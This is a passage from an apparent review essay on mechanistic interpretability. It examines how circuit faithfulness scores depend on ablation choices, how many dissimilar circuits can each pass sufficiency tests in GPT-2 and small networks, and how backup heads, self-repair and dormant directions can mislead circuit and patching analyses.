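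They conclude that a set of prompts does not have a best circuit until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. For IOI, the circuit must include the machinery for deciding that the next word is a name if the rest of the network is set to zero, but it only needs the machinery for choosing between the names if the rest is replaced with its average activations over similar sentences.

A clear question seems to make it easier to choose an ablation. Someone who wants to rebuild the behaviour from scratch should use zeros, and someone who wants to know what distinguishes two kinds of prompt should use values from those prompts. But the question may not settle the choice completely. Averages and resampled values from the same sentences are both meant to remove what distinguishes the sentences, yet they gave the IOI circuit different scores.

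Other researchers directly measure how the score depends on the replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps a set of heads fixed and reports the effect of removing them and of patching them in two directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct for all of these interventions. Some results hold across replacements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads to identify the backups in the IOI circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the replacement was zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise. A ranking based on ablating single heads scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

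Using the same replacement value would do little to make researchers' explanations agree. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in a search for the IOI circuit and converted each result into a short claim, for example that a few components in the late layers produce the behaviour. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a claim, and two claims picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. Fixing the ablation method reduced this only to 70%, while fixing the evaluation metric reduced it to 59%. Together, the ablation method and the choice of corrupted prompts had a large effect on the size of the circuit but a smaller effect on the claimed location of the behaviour in the model. The study covers one task in one small model.

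### Circuits that work with everything else at zero

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that the field has been too lenient, and that a circuit should do its task with the rest of the network set to zero, because any other value keeps traces of the original input. On the IOI task, they measured how similar the replacement activations were to the normal ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Averages scored 0.94 and activations from a matched prompt scored 0.996, compared with 0.60 for activations from an unrelated sentence.

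These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A matched prompt shares almost everything with the original, so we should expect most of the activation to stay the same. We need to know whether the small part that changed contained the information about which name is right, and overall similarity doesn't measure that.

Their search method, DiscoGP, uses gradient descent to choose which connections to keep, and sets the values on the others to zero. Training rewards a circuit for reproducing the model's answers, for using few connections, and for leaving the rest of the network unable to do better than guessing. On IOI, a DiscoGP circuit with 3% of the connections chose the right name every time. An ACDC circuit with 2.5% was right 51.6% of the time, when guessing between the two names would give 50%. A later version of the paper, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and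 Flexible Granularity* (2025), calls such self-contained parts sheaves. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues use "circuit" for a part that is causally relevant to a task and "sheaf" for one that can also do the task in isolation.

The comparison with ACDC is a little unfair. DiscoGP selected connections that work when the rest of the network is set to zero, while ACDC selected connections that work when the rest takes values from corrupted prompts. The 51.6% shows that ACDC's circuit doesn't work on its own, but the circuit may have omitted only what was the same on every prompt, as in the Tracr example. DiscoGP's IOI circuit includes all the MLP blocks, which suggests that much of what it adds is computation that isn't specific to IOI.

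The usual objection to sheaves is that zero is an unnatural value. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros partly because the results were noisy. Yu and colleagues reply that the noise came from a flaw in the circuit, not in the test. Later evidence suggests that the test is at least partly responsible. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, made by swapping parts of known ones. It counted how often the circuit that agreed less with the model on new prompts got the better faithfulness score.

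| Replacement used for the score | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled values | 4.4% of pairs | 6.1% of pairs |
| Averages | 6.2% | 24.7% |
| Zeros | 53.4% | 19.5% |

On the greater-than task, picking the circuit with the better zero-ablation score did slightly worse than chance. The comparison favours resampling, though, because the paper also used resampled values to measure agreement on new prompts. On IOI, averages did worse than zeros. The paper's explanation is what it calls context distortion, meaning that the remaining components receive inputs unlike their normal ones. In 100 selected cases where the score favoured the worse circuit, restoring some of the model's normal signals reversed the choice 96 times.

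A part can also score well when the rest of the network is set to zero because zeroing removes something that was interfering with it. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads outscored the proposed circuit on several languages when everything else was set to zero, but removing those heads from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report a small difference between groups of components that appears when the replacement values are resampled but not when they are zeros.

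The sheaf standard suits someone who wants to extract part of a model and run it separately. It is harder to justify as a test of how the intact model works, because the other components are still active there.

### Certified tests

Researchers can require the circuit to work with a range of replacement values instead of just one. Hadad and colleagues did this for small image classifiers, using the verification method described earlier, and also required the circuit to work across a range of inputs.

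The input test compared two versions of the same greedy search, both of which replaced the complement with zeros. The ordinary version removed a component if the circuit's outputs stayed close to the model's on sampled images. The certified version removed it only if a verifier could prove that the outputs stayed close for every image in a small region around the samples. The test repeated both searches for 100 batches of images from each dataset and measured how many of the ordinary circuits also stayed close to the model's outputs throughout the region.

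| Images | Ordinary circuits that held | Mean size, ordinary | Mean size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

All the certified circuits passed the test, which follows from how the search works. The guarantee required few extra components, at most about three on average. A circuit fails when the verifier cannot establish agreement across the whole region, so a circuit that fails may still be right on nearly all the images.

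A second test fixed the image and let the complement take any values it could have on some image in the region. Circuits found by replacing the complement with zeros passed in 38% to 58% of cases, and circuits found by replacing it with averages passed in 33% to 63%. Certified circuits of similar size always passed. Neither zeros nor averages were a good substitute for the range of values the complement naturally takes.

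The main drawback of certification is the time it takes. On the CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary search took a fraction of a second, while certification took about 50 minutes for the input test and 90 minutes for the replacement test. Verifiers can't yet handle anything like a current language model. A certificate also applies only to the region and tolerance the researcher chose, so the researcher still has to choose a background, though the certificate makes that choice explicit.

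### Scores that rise while the explanation stays the same

Anyone who knows how a test replaces the missing parts can also exploit it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows this for explanations that pick out words in a text, using the detector mentioned earlier. The system outputs 100% confidence in the predicted label when the detector recognises the explanation's words alone, and 0% when it recognises the text without them. On full texts, the system returns the original model's prediction. Explanation methods work from full texts, so the scores improve without changing the predictions or the explanations.

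The sufficiency score has less room to improve when the explanation already does well. On film reviews, the model was already 86% confident from the selected words alone, so the average score improved by only 0.05. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it improved by 0.20. The deletion score, which measures how much confidence falls without the selected words, improved by about 0.6 on both. With the detector, randomly chosen words got a combined score of 0.77 on the film reviews, higher than the 0.37 that the best real method got without it.

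This experiment concerned words rather than circuits, and the cheating was deliberate. Mahale nevertheless cites it as a reason to report each circuit metric separately. A circuit search could also produce a milder form of the problem by accident. If the search keeps whatever raises the score, it may select connections that happen to work well among the replacement values, although the model and its answers have not changed. Testing on new prompts won't reveal this if the replacement values come from the same source, but testing with a different kind of replacement might.

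### What a report has to state

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value and, for averages or resampled values, the inputs they came from. Researchers should also state whether they ablated components or connections, at which token positions, and which parts outside the circuit they left running. They should define the metric and the order of averaging, and give the score with everything ablated and the spread between prompts. If they used one kind of replacement to find the circuit and another to test it, they should report that too, because a low score may only reflect the mismatch.

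*Circuit Condensation* (2026) states that every removed connection carries its value from a corrupted prompt, and that its circuit sizes do not imply that the circuits work with all other activity set to zero. When removed connections carried average values instead, its documentation-completing circuits scored 0.00 in two models, but one in a third model still scored 0.92.

In the test of the IOI circuit, 26 heads, active only at their stated token positions, kept 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference. Every MLP block was running, and the other heads were set to their averages over similar sentences with three different names. Describing the circuit only as "87% faithful" leaves out most of what a reader needs.

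## Whether one circuit is sufficient or many are

If two researchers use the same sufficiency test with the same settings and find passing circuits that have almost nothing in common, passing the test cannot show that either circuit is the mechanism. The XOR network described earlier has sufficient circuits that share no components, but it was designed to have them. Experiments can test whether trained networks also have such circuits.

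### Every circuit in a small network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that always gave the network's answer on the test data.

Even one circuit can have many interpretations. We can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two methods have different intermediate steps. For each perfect circuit, Méloux and colleagues searched for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate that fits its activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. A match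 was perfect if changing those neurons always affected the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of circuit interpretations grows quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, even though this search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so a network that has to do more with the same neurons may have less room for alternatives. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

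The circuit counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms because they include every sufficient circuit, not just the minimal ones. But the inclusion of non-minimal circuits doesn't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations, or why two algorithms fit the same network perfectly.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues instead searched GPT-2 small for circuits that differ as much as possible. They used DiscoGP, the search described earlier that sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit R, they ran the search again with an added penalty:

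overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the connections e in R

Here |E| is the number of connections in the model, and σ(l_e) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the search currently gives to keeping connection e. The second search is therefore penalised for each connection it reuses, while its other objectives stay the same.

On IOI, this produced two circuits that chose the right name every time. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, each about 4% of the model's total. They share 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the two circuits' combined set. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

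Removing either IOI circuit from the full model reduced its accuracy at choosing the right name to about 46%, no better than guessing. This is odd because removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place. Either the few connections they share are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is not interfering with it.

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all 20. The penalty was not the main reason for the small overlap, because the circuits from 20 searches without it, each from a different random starting point, had only 20 connections in common.

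They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, and we would expect none to do so if the circuits were unrelated. Those 11 were enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time with everything else set to zero. The circuits also overlapped much more in their components than in their connections, so they differ mainly in how the components are connected.

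### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues searched those 11 connections for the smallest set that still worked and found a chain of three. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain produced the right name 86.7% of the time.

Head 7 in layer 10 is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, heads that normally make the right answer less likely. The chain feeds only the head's value input, which supplies the content it moves. Its query and key inputs, which determine where it attends, receive nothing, so it attends equally to every earlier position. If it lowers the logit of each name it reads, it will lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. This would explain how the circuit gets the right answer, but it would be a poor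 description of how the intact model does the task.

They also removed the three connections from the full model.

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can lose any one of the three connections, but not two. The connections are links in one chain, so cutting one should stop the flow as completely as cutting two. The result would make sense if they were parallel routes and the model needed two of them. At least some of the connections must therefore matter for another reason, which is unclear. The damaged model's accuracy of 31% is also worse than guessing, so it picks the wrong name more often than the right one. This suggests that the removals did more than delete information.

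Chen and colleagues conclude that the three connections together seem essential only when we treat IOI as a single task. When they banned all three, the search found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split the prompts into those that mention the right name first, as the Mary and John example does, and those that mention it second, the search found a sparse circuit for each half that worked well without any of the three.

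This is weak evidence against a common core, because each half is an easier task. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can score 100% by choosing the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. The failed search on the mixed prompts seems more relevant, since only those prompts rule out this shortcut.

### Sets of neurons that change an answer

When researchers at Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, a large open model, its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in such a group are needed and whether other neurons would work as well. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

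In the first study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. For eight of the ten questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce at least half of the full effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relies on. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular question. Separate subsets can therefore have the same effect without being competing explanations of how the model found the answer.

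The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values on the simpler question of who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate name more likely than the right answer for most questions, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

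| Model | Questions where the 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data. Substituting values from an unrelated question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from general disruption.

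These neurons are sufficient to change an answer while the rest of the model is running, but Yavuz didn't test whether any subset could produce "Scar" by itself. This distinction affects how many circuits are counted. In network B, ablating either route changes the answer, but only the two routes together are sufficient to produce it.

### Why there might be so many

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that unlike circuits should exist. It treats each connection e as making a fixed contribution to the output. This contribution is a list of D numbers, one for each output value recorded on each test prompt, and a circuit's effect is the sum of the lists for its connections. We divide the range of each number into cells of width δ. If no contribution is larger than B, the sums for circuits of s connections can fall into at most

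K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

combinations of cells. If the number of circuits is greater than K, at least two of them must fall into the same combination, so their outputs differ by at most δ everywhere. Only a limited number of circuits overlap heavily with any given one. If there are enough circuits for each combination, some pair must therefore have similar outputs and little overlap. And if the model's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits leave the answer unchanged.

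The argument needs strong assumptions. It treats each connection's contribution as fixed, but in a real network that contribution depends on which other connections are active, and these circuits leave out about 97% of them. More importantly, the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong. The theorem assumes that their outputs are already close to the model's in order to conclude that they match it. It therefore shows at most that if small faithful circuits are common enough, some of them will be very different from one another.

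The result also depends heavily on how much of the output we record. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹³⁷ possible circuits of 1,000 connections. If we divide the range of each output number into 100 cells and record only the logit difference, the circuits outnumber the possible combinations of cells for up to about 960 prompts. If we instead record the logits of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, a single prompt has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Dissimilar circuits with matching outputs may still exist in that case, but we can no longer prove it by counting.

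The experiments show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, with two targets. One rewarded only the right answer, and the other rewarded matching the model's probabilities for every token. They ran each search several times from different random starting points.

| Task | Target | Average connections | Lowest overlap between two runs | Connections in every run |
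|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | right answer | 320 | 0.064 | 35 |
| IOI | all probabilities | 499 | 0.340 | 226 |
| Python documentation | right answer | 1,749 | 0.109 | 329 |
| Python documentation | all probabilities | 3,428 | 0.344 | 1,570 |

Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for at most 0.05 at these sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra shared connections preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. That may be partly true, but it still means that some of the variety they found comes from requiring the circuits to match only one small part of what the model does.

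### Different circuits with a shared mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different while doing the same computation. They studied circuits that copy sequences, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should continue with "D". They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

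The circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did the circuits from repeated searches within one frequency band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections in a band appeared in all three of its searches. Each circuit still did about as well on the prompts from another search as on its own. Almost none of the connections that seemed specific to one band appeared in all three searches for that band. When these connections were added to the ones found in every condition, the gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band they came from.

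The connections found in all five conditions were not enough alone, keeping 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding those found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. The shared part also included most of the heads in a previously described copying mechanism, in which one head marks each word with the word before it and a later head uses the mark to find what comes next. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits rather than a unique mechanism.

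To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt when given one cue and answering from memory when given another. In six models where ablation had already shown that the rules used different components, their method found different circuits that also behaved differently. They did not test whether the frequency bands differ at particular token positions or in the features inside a component.

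Some of their other evidence is weaker. They copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt in another, and in the four larger models the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. This shows that the late part of the model stores the result in the same form across bands, but it is weaker evidence about how the model computed that result. They also report that pairs of circuits agreed on whether the answer was right in 78–93% of cases. But two unrelated circuits that are each right 88% of the time will agree on 79% of cases by chance, and at 96% accuracy they will agree on 92%.

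### A failed search for a second circuit

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* describes a more direct search for alternatives. After finding a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, the researchers deleted its connections and searched again in the rest of the model. In four models, the best new circuit had a faithfulness ratio below 0.0005. Even when they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best ratio was 0.056. Searches on three samples of prompts found nearly the same circuits, with overlaps between 0.8 and 1.

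This makes a completely separate circuit of moderate size unlikely, at least one that their search method could find. It doesn't rule out circuits that share a few vital connections with the first, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block. The two IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues share 96 connections, so deleting one circuit might have hidden the other. The agreement between samples is also limited evidence, because a search method can keep returning the same circuit when others would pass. The researchers say their result doesn't rule out every form of redundancy or show that the circuit is unique.

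### Circuits that fail on different prompts

Mahale replies directly to the idea that different circuits are interchangeable. The circuits come from the 7,561 combinations of settings described in the previous section, all for IOI in GPT-2 small. Half of all pairs shared 4% of their connections or less. If they were versions of one mechanism, they should at least succeed and fail on the same prompts, which Mahale measured with Cohen's kappa:

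κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two circuits are both right or both wrong on a prompt, and p_e is how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracies. The circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but chance alone would give about 59.7%, so κ was only 0.015, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

However, most of these circuits were not selected for sufficiency. Only 877 of the 7,561 combinations used a sufficiency score to choose the circuit, and more than half used a measure of how much damage removing it caused. A third of the circuits had just 10 connections, and at the least accurate size, circuits were right only 51% of the time. Two circuits with near-chance accuracy will have a κ near 0 whatever the model does. Poor accuracy can't fully explain the low κ, because κ was below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where the circuits were up to 95% accurate, so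 even good circuits mostly made their few mistakes on different prompts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words and kept the search method, ablation and metric fixed, whereas Mahale changed nearly everything. Searches with the same settings seem to find circuits that vary but share a core, while changing the settings can lead to circuits that behave differently. Both studies are also narrow in scope. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested one simple copying task, with a smaller check on subject–verb agreement, and Mahale tested a single task in one small model.

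### What to conclude from many circuits

One response is to accept each circuit that passes as a valid explanation. Chen and colleagues describe a circuit as one valid realisation among many, and Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. This is reasonable for someone who wants a small part that can do the task. Someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer needs more, because a passing score doesn't show whether the intact model uses the circuit's method. In network A, {r1} and {r2} both pass and both routes fired, so each circuit is a correct but partial explanation. The three-connection circuit also passes by a loose standard, but it probably gets the right name by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

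We could instead treat the whole set of circuits as the explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This is an easy way to remove accidents of a particular search, and more researchers should do it. But the result depends on how many runs must select a connection for it to be kept. Keeping only the connections that every run selects can leave too few to do the task, as it did in the largest Pythia model, while keeping those that any run selects produces a circuit that keeps growing as runs are added. Repeating the search also doesn't remove the biases of the search method. The set is more informative if its circuits all carry out the same steps, because those steps can then be the explanation. There is good evidence that they do for sequence copying, but not yet for IOI.

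The third response is to make the criterion stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation either to account for everything in the network, including a causal reason for leaving components out, or to pass several different kinds of test. Preferring the smallest circuit won't work because, as they point out, it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. Requiring circuits to match all of the model's probabilities made the IOI circuits much more alike, and testing on mixed prompts ruled out at least one shortcut. I would not count a circuit as a candidate mechanism unless it passed both tests.

 

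With stricter matching, the circuits grew by half on IOI and doubled in size on Python documentation, and the least similar pairs still overlapped by only about a third. Some alternative circuits pass however closely we compare outputs. In network C, {r1} and {r2} both pass, although only r1 fires on a normal input. To tell which of them produced the answer, we have to examine the network with both intact.

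## Circuits that could produce the answer but did not

If an ablation itself switches something on, a circuit can pass the sufficiency test even though it contributed nothing when the network answered.

### An unused route that passes

In network C, the second route is active only when the first is inactive (r2 = 1 − r1), and producing the answer requires the two to total 1.

| Run | r1 | r2 | Total | Result |
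|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 | answers |
| Only r1 kept | 1 | 0 | 1 | answers |
| Only r2 kept | 0 | 1 | 1 | answers |
| r1 ablated, r2 frozen at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 | no answer |

Both routes pass the sufficiency test, and minimality can't separate them, since each is a single component. The ordinary necessity test makes things worse. Ablating r1 while everything else runs is the same intervention as keeping only r2, so the network still answers and r1 looks unnecessary. (Completeness rejects each route alone and accepts only the pair.)

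The last row does separate them. If we freeze r2 at 0, its value in the normal run, and then ablate r1, the answer disappears. If we freeze r1 at 1 and ablate r2, the answer stays. So the answer on the normal input came through r1.

Philosophers call this preemption. One cause produces the effect and in doing so stops a second cause that would otherwise have produced it. For example, a hospital's lights run on mains power while a generator stands ready to start if the mains fail. The mains power the lights, even though the lights would stay on without them. Preemption is a standard difficulty for theories that define a cause as something the effect depended on. A common remedy is to hold the backup in its actual state. If the generator is kept off, the lights do depend on the mains, because they would go out if the mains failed.

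The remedy doesn't help with overdetermination. In network A both routes fire, so if we ablate r1 while freezing r2 at its normal value of 1, the network still produces the answer.

Freezing puts network C in a state it can't otherwise reach, with r1 and r2 both 0. That would be a serious problem if we wanted to predict what the network does when r1 fails. But we want to know what each route contributed on a normal input, and r2 contributed nothing. For someone who wants to stop the network from answering, r2 matters as much as r1.

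### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

GPT-2 small has something close to network C's structure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablated the model's three main name mover heads. On the paper's prompts, this reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, as the eight backup name movers raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

A circuit that contains everything except the three main name mover heads therefore keeps 89% of the logit difference. Researchers who aim for 85% would accept it, even though those heads help write "Mary" into the output in the normal run. Nobody would propose a circuit this large, but a search for a small one could also substitute other heads for the ones the model normally uses.

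The backups are a less clear case than r2, because they already contribute 0.57 in the normal run. To see how much their extra activity matters, the paper ablated the main name movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. Two thirds of the original preference remained without the main name movers or the extra activity of the known backups, so other parts of the model must also support the answer.

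The paper's method for finding backups compares the effect of ablating a head u in two situations:

score(u) = size of effect with S already ablated − size of effect in the normal model

The researcher chooses a set of components S, here the three main name movers. In network C, let S contain only r1. Ablating r2 changes the total by 0 in the intact network and by 1 after r1 is removed, so r2 scores 1. A component that never does anything scores 0. The paper proves that no score based only on individual components in the intact network can always distinguish a backup from an idle component, because a completely silent backup can look exactly like an idle one.

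To check that the result was not just a general reaction to damage, the paper replaced the name movers with 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. Rankings based on these sets identified the backups worse than chance, scoring 0.40 where chance is 0.5. The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests, the score usually agreed with how much repair a head did, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

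We also can't tell from this method which component produced the answer. If we let S be r2 instead, r1 scores 1 as well. Ablating r1 in the normal network leaves the total at 1, but ablating it after ablating r2 takes the total to 0. The score shows that each route can compensate for the loss of the other, but we have to look at the normal run to see which one fired.

### Self-repair in larger models

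In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers respond.

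McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 increased their contribution and partially compensated for the loss, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when its old ones were cut off.

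It is not clear why this model repairs itself. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could explain it by favoring networks with backup parts, but this model was trained without dropout.

They also noticed that late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed less when an attention layer was missing. This softens the damage without any backup taking over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair works like this. They gradually changed the signal from an important component and measured how later components responded. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer, a later component's contribution should be

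E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost would stay flat and then rise. A component that always responds in proportion to the signal gives a straight line, and if γ is negative it works as a counterweight. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later directions they tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach fitted the line, all of them counterweights.

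The lines predicted intermediate doses fairly well, but Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might too. Which account is right matters little for sufficiency. In Network C, r2 = 1 − r1 is also a straight line with a negative slope, yet r2 contributed nothing to the normal answer. A counterweight that normally opposes the answer explains it even less well, but can support the answer once the ablation is strong enough.

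Repair in real models may combine several mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and attributed 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to other heads and MLP blocks contributing more to the answer. The rest came from the weakening of heads that suppress copying and from the model's final normalisation step, which rescales its internal state. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it could include some components opposing the answer less as well as backup components supporting it more. Repair also occurred when the heads were damaged by compressing their weights, so it isn't specific to ablation. Ahmad and colleagues summarise *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) as concluding that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, which fits these results.

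### A dormant direction

Patching can also activate a pathway that the network was not using. Researchers often suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction in a component's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of them. To patch along that direction, they replace the activation's value along it with the value from another run and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer changes as expected, they may conclude that the direction represents the concept. This tests whether a patch is enough to change an answer, not whether a circuit can produce one alone, but the conclusion can be wrong for much the same reason.

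Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from a run on x′ = 5, where the state is (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit and the dormant one. The two states lie at 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, so patching moves the first by 4/√2, which adds (2, 2, 0). The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

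| What we patch | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| all three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Judged by the output alone, v is as good as h3. But v uses the variation in h1, which does not affect the output, to set h2 to 2, a value h2 never has on any input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. On IOI sentences, the output of the S-inhibition heads determines whether the name movers avoid the first name or the second. The MLP block in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but seems to contribute little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to search by gradient descent for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They scored each patch by the percentage by which it reduced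 the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average.

| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block removed almost half of the model's preference, while patching the whole block slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that does not itself change the block's output. In the residual stream, however, all three patches had similar effects, and further tests supported the learned direction there.

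Disconnected directions are easy to find in an MLP block. This block turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions when patching facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that a well-known method of editing facts can work through a dormant direction, so a successful edit doesn't establish that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

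### Whether the direction is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for the illusion also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they remove the disconnected part of h3 and patch along what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 fails the test, although everyone agrees that it carries the input.

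The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remaining direction, which is shorter than the original. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output goes back to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse, which is wrong in this example. But their broader point still holds, because v also gives 5 after the same treatment. Only one direction affects this network's output, so removing the disconnected part of h3 and of v leaves the same thing. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one here, with or without rescaling.

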